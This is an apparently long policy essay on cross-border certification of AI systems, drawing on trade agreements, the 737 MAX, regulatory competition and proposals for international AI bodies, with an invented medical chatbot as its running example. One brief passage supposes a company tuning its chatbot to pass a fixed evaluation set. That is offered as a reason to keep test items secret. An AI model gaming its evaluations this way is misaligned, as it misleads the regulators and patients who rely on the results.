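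The savings from mutual recognition in other industries seem modest. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that rules and other non-tariff barriers added about 21.5% to the cost of American goods exported to the EU and 25.4% to the cost of EU goods exported to the US. They think repeated testing and certification probably accounted for no more than a few percentage points, because most of the cost comes from making products that meet different rules. In telecoms equipment, estimated costs stayed at around 19% and 23% even though a mutual recognition agreement was working well. These estimates leave out delays in approval, which could matter more for AI than for most goods because a model that waits six months for a second certificate may be out of date.

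### Who gains and who is shut out

Mutual recognition seems to increase trade between the countries that agree to it. Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found this effect using a dataset they built of agreements by industry. The effect on other countries depended on the agreements' rules of origin, which determine whether a product from a third country can benefit.

Mattoo gives examples of both kinds. Under the EU's early agreements with the United States and Canada, a product from a third country could enter through one signatory, pass its assessment there and be accepted throughout the area. The agreements with Australia and New Zealand had stricter rules of origin, so a third-country maker still had to have its product assessed in each market, and while its own costs didn't rise, its competitors' costs fell.

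*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004), an earlier draft, gives figures for 42 countries between 1986 and 2001. Agreements with restrictive rules of origin cut imports from excluded countries by about 38% in the affected industries, while agreements without such rules increased imports from both members and outsiders. Developing countries suffered most from exclusion. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because in the same model trade among members rises about tenfold under the restrictive agreements. Chen and Mattoo attribute that rise to the low initial level of trade.

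Other studies broadly agree that accepting foreign assessments helps trade. Orefice and two co-authors found that mutual recognition increased trade more than harmonisation did, because of the recognition of conformity assessment. Correia de Brito and colleagues report a different ranking from the same team's work, with harmonisation ahead of mutual recognition overall but behind it for conformity assessment alone. They also cite a study by Baller, in which agreements encouraged companies to start exporting and strongly helped existing exporters of medical devices, but did little for existing exporters of telecoms equipment.

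All this evidence is about physical goods, and a chatbot has no obvious origin. It could come from a Canadian company, run on an American model and use an Indian medical database. If the EU and the United States recognised each other's AI assessments only for products "made" in either place, a Nairobi start-up's product might be excluded even if it used the same American model. Correia de Brito and colleagues found few agreements with rules of origin, so negotiators have many examples of agreements without them.

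### The EU and the United States, 1998

The most ambitious early attempt, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998), ended badly for our chatbot's product category. The agreement had six sectoral annexes, and business leaders on both sides lobbied for it under the slogan of one standard and one test, accepted everywhere.

| Annex | What happened |
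|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | In operation from 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never started |
| Medicine factories | Failed at first, and a new version began in 2017 |
| Medical devices | Never started |

By the OECD paper's count, the parts that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had in mind.

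The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because the two sides disagreed over who would check the assessors. The agreement gave that job to European authorities, but OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, insisted on visiting European laboratories itself and charging them for the visits. It also complained that applications were incomplete or not in English. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a cooperative committee could have resolved this, which is probably right, since translating applications is not hard. But American companies had little to gain from making the agreement work. Europe already let them declare the safety of their own electrical goods, and some of them liked the protection that American certification gave them at home.

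American and European regulators spent years trying to build trust over medical devices. Under the medical device annex to their mutual recognition agreement, European assessors would inspect factories and evaluate some lower-risk devices for the American regulator, the FDA, and American assessors would do similar work for Europe. *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (FDA, 2002), a joint progress report, records that after the three-year trial neither side was ready to list a single assessor. They extended the trial by two years. Over the next 12 months they did six joint audits, and the FDA confirmed that two European assessors met its criteria. The annex was defunct by the end of 2003.

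The FDA's doubts were reasonable. It had to judge the laws, inspectors and habits of 15 countries, and it complained that it lacked the money for the job. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise on health for the sake of the trade balance. AI regulators dealing with the EU would face the same problem with 27 countries, several of which were slow to set up their AI authorities.

The successful annexes covered easier subjects. Telecoms companies needed their equipment to work together, and they already relied heavily on international standards. Europe also began to let manufacturers declare that their own telecoms equipment met the rules, which left less work for American assessors. The two sides quickly concluded a separate agreement on ship equipment in 2004 because both already followed International Maritime Organization rules.

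Inspection of medicine factories is the most encouraging case. The US and EU tried again with a version that began in 2017, under which the FDA assessed inspectors one EU country at a time. It had accepted all of them by July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement, though few AI companies would want to wait that long. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe called it by far the biggest of the EU's agreements on such inspections, but also reported that the European regulator was in no hurry to negotiate more.

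### Common Criteria

Governments already have experience of recognising each other's software tests. The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Under a 1998 arrangement, about 30 countries accept certificates from members whose schemes have passed a review by the others. India issues certificates under the arrangement. China and Russia are not members, although both have used versions of the criteria at home.

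The standard has seven levels of scrutiny. Members used to recognise each other's certificates up to level four. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level two, except for products tested against a detailed profile that members had written together. Deeper evaluations were slow and expensive, and laboratories did not always do them in the same way. A smaller group of European countries continued to accept deeper evaluations from one another.

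Thirty governments could agree on shallow AI tests, or on deep tests whose details they had worked out together, but they couldn't keep up an agreement to trust each other's laboratories to run deep tests in their own way. For a chatbot, a shallow test might be 200 standard conversations, while a deep one would include experts who spend weeks trying to make the chatbot fail. Two good laboratories are most likely to get different results from these expert attacks, which also tend to reveal the most serious faults.

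Common Criteria certificates apply to one version of a product in one configuration. If a company fixes a security hole, the fixed version may no longer be certified, and customers then have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. The scheme has a simpler procedure for minor changes, but someone has to decide which changes are minor, and that is much harder when the product is a language model. A few new lines in a chatbot's instructions can change how it responds to a user who reports chest pain, while moving it to a new server may not affect its responses.

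### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program succeeded where the medical part of the EU–US agreement had failed, and the FDA took part in both. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States started it as a pilot in 2014 and have run it as a regular programme since 2017. An approved auditor visits a device maker, checks its quality management against an international standard and the extra requirements of each country where it sells, and writes a report that all five regulators can use.

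Regulators use the audit differently. Canada requires it for most devices above the lowest risk class. The FDA accepts the audit report in place of its routine inspections, but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. Brazil can use the report instead of sending its own inspectors to decide whether a factory meets its manufacturing rules. Thousands of sites now take part. Small makers objected to the cost when Canada made the audit compulsory, and regulators shortened it for some of them.

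The programme probably works because it requires less of regulators. They assess the auditors together, so the FDA doesn't have to accept an auditor only because a foreign government has vouched for it. Each regulator still decides for itself whether a device may go on sale. Auditors must also tell the regulators within five working days if they find a threat to public health or a very serious failure.

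Brazil's participation shows that a BRICS member can share an audit with the United States and Japan without giving up its own rules. The Russian-Indian seal would be a much larger commitment, since it is supposed to replace a second licence.

But like ISO/IEC 42001, the programme audits companies, so it wouldn't show whether our chatbot misses heart attacks in women. It also wouldn't help the Canadian company expand much, because none of its three target markets is a full member. European notified bodies may still consider the reports in their own follow-up audits.

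### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other more than regulators in almost any other field. The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed does most of the approval work, and regulators in other countries review selected parts before adding their own approval. This system has served passengers well for decades, but in 2017 it also helped a fatal design error spread around the world.

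Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but the American regulator, the FAA, never assessed the final version as a whole. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Regulators elsewhere relied largely on the FAA's approval. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

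Foreign regulators might have missed the fault even if they had done the whole review themselves. Like the FAA, they would have depended on documents in which Boeing understated what the software could do. A second review adds little unless the reviewers can get the facts independently.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March. The FAA then invited NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the EU, to review how it had approved the flight controls. In October 2019 they reported that the FAA had received only fragmentary information about MCAS. Political rivals can evidently review a safety approval together when they all have passengers at risk.

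The EU's aviation regulator also ran its own review before it let the aircraft fly again. It examined the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS, studied how pilots would cope with several alarms at once, and did its own test flights. It approved the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with added conditions. For instance, pilots could now switch off a distracting false stall warning, and airlines temporarily could not fly certain high-precision approaches. Boeing also agreed to work on another source of data to back up the sensors. The review delayed airlines but made the aircraft safer.

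Importing regulators can still rely on foreign regulators for some tests, since repeating every test on every aircraft would take engineers away from looking for the next flaw like MCAS. But they should choose for themselves which features to re-examine. The best candidates are features that are new, can cause deaths and depend on a single safeguard. In our chatbot, this would be the rule that decides whether a patient needs an ambulance.

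### Models that change every month

An aircraft design can stay much the same for years, while the American laboratory might update the model behind our chatbot every month. At that rate, a three-year trial period like the one for medical devices in 1998 would span 36 versions. Regulators can build confidence in a laboratory, which will keep most of its staff and methods after the next update, but not in a product that changes so fast.

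A certificate for the company's management can remain valid after a model update, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. The laboratory's result is much better evidence, but only for the version it tested.

Each result should therefore identify the exact version of the model, the instructions and the medical database. The Canadian company may not know when the American laboratory has changed something, so a recognition agreement would be of little use unless the supplier had to announce its updates or keep the tested version available.

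Repeating all the tests each month isn't realistic, since even the cheaper arrangement in the invented example would cost €5.28 million a year. The laboratory could instead rerun a fixed set of conversations automatically after each update, perhaps for €10,000 a time, and send the scores to all five regulators. This would catch an update that made the chatbot worse at something the set covers, but not a new kind of fault. A company that saw the same conversations every month could also tune its chatbot to pass them, so the laboratory would need to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

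The five-day warning from the medical device audits and a regulator's right to act alone would both carry over well. If the June update sends women with heart attacks home, the regulator in Delhi shouldn't have to wait for the one in Toronto to withdraw its certificate. An agreement could let any member suspend a version immediately if it sends the others the conversations that prompted the suspension.

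## Competition between regulators

Governments know that companies may look for the most lenient certifier, and they may respond to each other's tests by loosening their own to attract companies or tightening them to win public trust. Competition over AI rules has so far had both effects. New York and Illinois have built on California's law, while competitive pressure probably helped weaken parts of the EU's. Most other governments have adopted the language of AI safety but require little of the companies that build the models.

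### Why competition might help

The idea comes from a problem in public finance. People who want better parks or more police have a reason to understate how much they want them, in the hope that their neighbours will pay, so no ordinary market can reveal how much a government should spend. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal their preferences when they choose where to live. Parents may choose a town that spends heavily on schools, and golfers may choose one with a municipal course. The more towns there are and the more they differ, the closer each family can get to the mix of services and taxes it wants.

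Strict and light AI regimes could compete for companies and users in a similar way. But Tiebout's model depends on assumptions that mostly fail for AI:

| Tiebout's assumption | AI regulation |
|---|---|
| People can move freely | Companies can choose where to seek a certificate, but few patients can choose their regulator |
| People know how the towns differ | Few users know which tests a chatbot has passed |
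| There are many towns | Only a handful of governments test AI before release |
| One town's services don't affect people in another | A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people everywhere |

The companies that choose a regime are also not the people who bear the risk. In Tiebout's model, a family that chooses a town with a badly run beach has to use that beach. But an AI company can choose a lenient regime and leave patients to bear the consequences, so the number of companies a regime attracts is weak evidence of whether it protects anyone.

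A more modest argument for competition is that it lets regulators compare different rules, which they couldn't do if every country adopted the same one. Nobody yet knows whether independent audits, published safety plans or government tests prevent the most harm. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the hope that the EU's AI Act will become the global standard with the view that it is one of several approaches that regulators can learn from cooperatively. The second view seems wiser for a law whose main duties haven't started. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warn that countries that copy the Act may also copy its shortcomings.

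Competition can also push regulators to strengthen weak rules. A company that already publishes a safety plan for California can hardly tell New York that publishing one is impossible. Competition can expose useless rules as well. If one country drops a test and its accident rate stays the same, other countries have good reason to drop it too.

These benefits depend on someone measuring the results. Two countries with different rules and incompatible incident counts aren't running much of an experiment.

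### Undercutting, shopping and capture

The classic fear is a "race to the bottom", in which each government loosens its rules to attract business from the others. American company law is the usual example. More than half of America's large listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, although few do most of their work there. Critics think Delaware attracts them with rules that favour managers over shareholders, while defenders credit its experienced courts.

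Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, thinks the general fear that competition between regulators weakens standards is overdone. Companies have not moved in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules, though some have, and trade has often made rules stricter. But if countries recognise each other's AI certificates, a company can send its documents to a different assessor without having to move a factory.

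Technology companies chose among the EU's national regulators under the GDPR, and Ireland ended up policing companies that its low taxes had attracted, according to Euro Prospects, a European affairs site. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by having the AI Office in Brussels supervise general-purpose models.

Notified bodies still compete for the manufacturers who pay them. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a European notified body willing to approve it. The EU has since tightened its rules for these bodies, but an assessor that rejects too many chatbots can still lose customers to a more lenient one.

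A regulator can also come to serve the companies it is supposed to control, which economists call capture. The regulator of a small country whose best jobs come from one AI laboratory is easy to capture. Rival regimes offer some protection, because a company that captures one regulator still has to deal with the others. A single world regulator would be harder to capture, but a company that succeeded would gain far more.

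### How strict rules spread

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom, which he called the California effect. California had stricter rules on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, but its market was too big for car makers to ignore. They could save money by building more of their cars to the same design. Other states later adopted California's rules.

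*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the EU and argued that the EU can set rules for the world without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Bradford's later article lists five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, a capable regulator and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The targets of its rules must be unable to move elsewhere. Finally, companies must find it impossible, illegal or too expensive to follow different rules in different markets, a condition Bradford calls "non-divisibility".

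Moving away is a realistic way to avoid some AI rules but not others. People in Lyon won't move to Singapore for a less cautious chatbot, so a company that wants their business has to follow EU rules. But data centres and the engineers who train the models can move elsewhere. The EU can therefore control what companies sell in Europe more easily than where they develop it.

Strict rules can then spread when companies voluntarily follow them everywhere or when other governments copy them into law. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that has already paid to meet the strict rules may want its government to impose them on competitors at home. Bradford thinks governments often don't copy the rules. Much of global business follows EU rules while other countries' laws stay the same.

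Bradford also expects the stricter of two rival rules to win. That makes sense when both rules limit the same thing, such as exhaust fumes, but not for the EU and China. Their rules require different things, so companies will probably keep making a separate version for China or stay out of that market.

### One version or two?

A simple model with invented figures shows when a strict rule spreads. A company sells a chatbot in one strict market and four lax ones. Using the strict version costs it €3 million in each lax market, partly in extra work and partly in lost sales to customers who find that version too cautious. The company can avoid this cost by keeping a second, laxer version, but then it has to build, test and update both.

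The company uses the strict version everywhere if keeping two versions costs more than the €12 million (4 × €3 million) of extra compliance in the lax markets.

| | Keeping two versions costs €20m | Keeping two versions costs €1m |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the strict version everywhere | €12m | €12m |
| Cost of two versions | €20m | €1m |
| Cheaper choice | One strict version | Two versions |
| Least the strict market must earn for the company to stay | €17m | €6m |

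The last row adds the option of leaving the strict market, assuming that meeting the rules there costs the company another €5 million. Leaving saves that €5 million plus the lower of the two costs in the table. If the strict market earns the company €10 million, it stays if it can split its product cheaply and otherwise leaves.

A rule that is hard to confine to one market can therefore protect people in all five, or it can leave people in the strict market without the product. Bradford thinks leaving the EU is rarely an option, which is probably true of the largest companies but less true of our small Canadian company. Even a large company can withhold individual products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its new image-handling models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

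In the model, a second government can also make a large difference by adopting the same rule. If keeping two versions costs €10 million and selling the strict version everywhere would cost €12 million, the company will keep two. Then one of the four lax markets adopts the strict rule. The company now has to comply there anyway, and extending the strict version to the other three costs only €9 million, so it drops the lax version and those three countries get the stricter product without changing their laws.

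### Paperwork or the model itself?

Whether the EU's AI rules will spread depends largely on how cheaply companies can comply with different rules in different countries. Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that they can mostly do this cheaply, according to Schwab and colleagues. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. By contrast, an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it, giving European customers the full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum.

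Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in the Global South, reached the opposite conclusion about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself throughout, and that because customising a model for each market is expensive, the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

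The two disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model, but thinks those rules will shape practice only if the EU makes them specific early enough. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* took a sensible approach to the question in 2022, when *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) judged different products and requirements separately. The same approach helps here:

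| Requirement | Cost of limiting it to one market | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Technical files and risk reports | Low | Small, unless the company publishes or reuses them |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Low | Small |
| Filters that block certain answers | Low, since the company can switch them by country | Small |
| Safety training | Moderate or high | Large, unless the company keeps two models |
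| Tests for dangerous abilities | High, since the result applies wherever the model is on sale | Large |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Very high, since thieves need only one copy | Large |

Safety training is the hardest to judge. A laboratory can finish one partly trained model in two ways, which costs much less than building a second model from nothing. But it then has to test both versions and repeat the work after every update, so a laboratory that updates its models monthly would probably rather keep one version.

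Christoph therefore seems right about most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and Iradukunda seems right about the most important parts of the Code. But the Code lets each company decide how much risk it considers acceptable, so a company could set limits that its model already meets and change nothing. A shared model can spread weak safety criteria around the world as easily as strong ones.

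A report format can spread between countries if reusing it is cheaper than starting again. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (February 2026) imagines a compliance team choosing between a report written only for Europe and one that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could also use. If the EU accepts reports in any format, other governments will design their own, and the team may end up writing five. Christoph expects reuse to appeal mostly to countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer to develop local assessors, even at a higher cost.

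A late standard can also make rules more divisible than they needed to be. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's warning that companies without clear guidance build compliance systems around their own reading of the rules, and that these systems become expensive to merge later.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at the developers of the most capable models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their models and disclose critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Two other states have since built on it:

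| State | Start | What the law changes or adds |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| New York | January 2027 | Similar duties with a shorter incident deadline |
| Illinois | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require such audits.

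This looks much more like Vogel's race to the top than a race to the bottom. New York kept its tougher deadline but adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, so companies have one definition to work with. None of the three states seems to have tried to attract laboratories with weaker duties.

One reason may be that a state would gain little by undercutting other states' standards. A laboratory that moved its offices to Texas would still want customers in New York. And because it offers the same models across the country, an audit for Illinois could also help people in Texas by revealing a problem, provided the results reach them.

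It is less clear that the states are learning from each other's results. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for about six months, and California won't publish its first yearly summary of incidents until 2027. Illinois could learn from how California had written its law and how companies had reacted, but it had little evidence on whether the law had prevented any harm. The first meaningful comparison of results will come after the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

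Three states are also a small and favourable sample, because it would leave out any state that kept its rules weak to please companies. And the experiment can continue only if the federal government allows it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to *The Washington Effect* from CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe.

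### Did competition delay the EU's rules?

One plausible explanation for the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Omnibus gives this as a reason.

The other explanation is competitive pressure. CEPA connects the calls for a pause to fears that Europe would fall behind the United States, which has lighter rules, and to a new European Commission more interested in competitiveness. Raposo notes that supporters presented the Omnibus as protecting competitiveness. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources can't settle how much outside pressure mattered compared with the practical problems.

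Missing standards explain a delay well, but they don't explain why machinery makers won an exemption from the EU AI Act's direct requirements after pressure from Germany. Missing tools also didn't always cause a delay. According to World Commerce Review, the EU's rules on labelling AI content took effect in August 2026 although the means of checking compliance weren't ready.

The Omnibus also added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, so a simple race to the bottom doesn't fit the evidence either. Most likely, late standards made some delay hard to avoid, and worries about competitiveness influenced what else the EU gave up.

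Some of that pressure would have existed without a rival regulator. German machine makers would want lighter rules even if the United States had stricter ones. Regulatory competition strengthened their case because they could point to American companies that faced fewer duties.

### Washington reverses course

Europeans were worried about the United States in 2025, when it was loosening its AI rules. In January an executive order reversed the previous administration's AI policy, and in July an action plan put innovation and American technological leadership first. *Patchwork vs Framework* (2026) describes a federal approach that relied on existing consumer and employment law, plus a voluntary risk framework.

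In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

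Lawfare's description seems right, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market will not treat a request for access as optional. The EU signed the Omnibus on 8 July, a week after Anthropic's models came back. European politicians had thus loosened some rules partly to keep up with the United States, which was tightening its control.

None of the theories predicts this very well. The US government doesn't appear to have copied a stricter foreign rule, and it didn't need to attract the laboratories because they were already American. Export controls exist mainly to protect national security, and a government that fears what a model can do may restrict it regardless of what other countries require.

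Other governments can learn little from the American controls. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Without the criteria, the EU can't judge whether an American review covers anything in its own rules, and researchers can't tell whether the reviews make models safer. A secret test may still stop a dangerous release, but secrecy removes most of the benefits that supporters of competition expect from several regimes.

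The controls also affect people who have no say in them. If they made the model behind a Canadian company's triage chatbot unavailable for three weeks, patients in Lyon would lose the service even though it had passed every European test. Governments that already want their own AI will see this as another reason to build it. That could lead to more regimes, designed as much to secure supply as to ensure safety.

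### Twenty governments, few duties

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few countries with laws similar to the AI Act, which suggests that the Act isn't spreading through legislation. Peru had two AI laws that followed the European approach, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws, but Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 and Brazil's still hasn't passed.

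The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues examines the EU and 19 countries that have no developer at the very top of the field. It looks for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions cover at least three. But Chile, one of the sixteen, has only a bill, and France and Germany get their binding rules from the EU.

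Much less of this has legal force:

| | On paper | With force behind it |
|---|---|---|
| All provisions | 382 | 85 are binding (22%), and the EU and Brazil have 44 of them |
| Provisions on evaluating AI | 136 | 6 are binding |
| Jurisdictions with an evaluation body | 11 | Only the EU's can act on what it finds |
| Absolute bans | 39 | 12 name a way to detect violations |

The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the main text lists an article of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. That article directs companies to try to get certain systems certified before offering them, so the abstract is more accurate in practice. The abstract also omits China, which requires tests before most public chatbots can launch.

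Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 allow or require companies to assess themselves, and only 30 provide for an independent assessor. Most provisions that call for a safety test don't define a passing result. Fewer than a quarter of those on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority, so a regulator in one country usually has no results to share with a regulator in another.

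Some of the agreement between countries may come from the study's design. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's law and from OECD and G7 documents, and they acknowledge that this favours the EU. A government that controlled AI very differently could appear to have done nothing.

Official guidance can also carry force without being law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's advice risks its licence. In Chile, a recommendation from the consumer agency was enough to get chatbots on commercial websites to identify themselves as AI. Schwab and colleagues also suggest that countries without a leading laboratory may sensibly regulate banks, hospitals and public agencies rather than foreign developers they can't reach.

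Competition may be discouraging some governments from adopting strict AI rules. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding bills, while several countries with stronger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. A Canadian expert attributed Canada's reluctance to pass a general AI law to its wish to commercialise the technology. Fear of burdening domestic companies could explain this pattern, but the study's data can't establish that it does.

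On balance, the study's evidence looks more like governments imitating each other than learning from each other. Learning would mean copying rules that had worked and dropping those that hadn't, but many of these texts date from 2023 to 2026, before anyone had much evidence about results. They tend to repeat each other's subjects and leave out the parts that would show whether a rule works, such as a pass mark, an independent check or a consequence for failure.

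South Korea adopted the EU's idea of using computing power to identify the riskiest models, but set its threshold ten times higher and added two conditions, so the two laws cover different sets of models. If India builds its proposed penalty-free incident database and receives more useful reports than countries that threaten fines, other governments will have evidence that the design works as well as a text to copy.

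## Designs for a common core with regional additions

Governments could agree on a few tests for dangers that cross borders and keep their own rules for everything else. Diplomats took up parts of this idea in November 2026. The hard part is bringing in the United States and China, because penalizing countries that stay out works badly when those countries make the best AI.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

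Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would judge whether a government has adequate rules for AI and can enforce them, and leave the inspection of companies to that government. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for the most capable civilian models. Military AI stays outside the scheme.
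2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It might require licences for large data centres, for the companies that train the biggest models, and for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk).
3. The organisation examines the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country or refuses.
4. Certified countries ban products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries advanced chips and models.
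5. In the strictest version, a country that doesn't apply these trade bans loses its own certificate.

The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a rule-breaker is expensive, so each government waits for another to do it. Under this scheme, a government that wanted to be lenient would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

National regulators inspect the laboratories in their own countries so that secrets do not leave the country, and an American laboratory would not have to admit a Chinese inspector. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and AI companies would benefit from avoiding international inspectors. But few governments with leading laboratories would accept international inspectors anyway.

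Aviation already works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines based in countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though better aircraft probably explain much of the improvement. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists countries with weak rules against money laundering. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is decent evidence that blacklisting changes laws, though not that it reduces money laundering.

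### If the United States or China stays out

The trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, because they give up the outsiders' AI. In an invented example, a medium-sized country gains €10 billion a year from American AI, €3 billion from Chinese AI and €2 billion from AI made elsewhere. Enforcing the standards would cost it €0.5 billion. Members and outsiders each trade AI only within their own group.

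| Who stays out | Country's loss if it joins | Country's loss if it stays out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | €0.5bn | €15bn | Join |
| China | €3.5bn | €12bn | Join |
| United States | €10.5bn | €5bn | Stay out |
| Both | €13.5bn | €2bn | Stay out |

For this country, the scheme would work without China but not without the United States. A country that relied mostly on Chinese models would need China to take part, but not the United States. The world could then split into two trading blocs, each with its own certificate, which would be worse than the current confusion. Our Canadian company's triage chatbot runs on an American model, so if the United States had no certificate, France would have to ban the chatbot even if Canada had an excellent regulator.

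Neither the United States nor China would clearly qualify today. The American government keeps the criteria for its model reviews secret, so an outside body couldn't assess them. China has a capable regulator, but its main chatbot test doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

Trager and colleagues admit that if a key country left the strict version, others might follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none. They suggest that a smaller group could start and let others join later. Members could also soften the ban by allowing a product from an uncertified country if its developer let an approved laboratory test the model. That would keep American AI on sale and put the pressure on companies, although the US government could forbid them to cooperate.

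### One body or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements. The table applies their criteria to AI certification.

| Criterion | An example from history | For AI certification | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | One respected certificate could discourage weaker rivals | One body |
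| Cost and participation | Hundreds of environmental treaties overstretch small delegations | Few poor countries or charities can send AI experts to a dozen forums | One body |
| Speed | Tariff talks took 8 months with 19 countries and 91 months with 125 | Tests may need to change several times a year | Many bodies |
| Brittleness | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s | A bad test, or a board that companies had captured, would affect every member | Many bodies |
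| Breadth or depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Strict pass marks could keep out the countries that matter most | Many bodies |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property until they reached the WTO | Companies could seek a lenient certifier, but governments could also escape a deadlocked forum | Depends |
| Coordination | The ozone treaty encouraged gases that turned out to warm the climate | One body could prevent conflicting demands, though separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves | Depends |

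Slow negotiation looks like the most serious problem. Talks that began in December 2026 and took 91 months would end in July 2034, when today's tests would be useless. But talks can be faster. Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommend watching whether the existing bodies fill the gaps by themselves. One reason to doubt that they will is that near-miss reporting is still mostly voluntary.

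The importance of each criterion also depends on the rule. As many countries as possible should share tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens, because one careless country can endanger the rest. A disagreement between India and China about what a chatbot may say about history doesn't put people in France at risk. This difference is the main argument for centralising some tests and leaving others to the regions.

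### A layered design

No government has proposed the following design in full, but most of its parts exist somewhere. Here is how it would treat our chatbot:

| Layer | What it covers | Who decides | What happens to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of control | An international board | The American model takes these tests once per version, and every member gets the results |
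| Shared incident format | Serious incidents and near misses | The board sets the format, and each country sets its own penalties | Delhi and Beijing receive the report on the heart attacks in Lyon in a form they can use |
| Regional rules | Language, rights, content and local medical practice | Each country or region | France checks for discrimination, China checks political content, and India tests in Hindi |

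The three dangers in the core can all cross borders, and American and Chinese testers already look for some of them in each other's models. Core tests would use a common scale to rate how much help a model gives, instead of a single pass or fail. The board could require minimum safeguards, such as protection against theft of the weights, for models at the top of the scale, and governments could add stricter safeguards.

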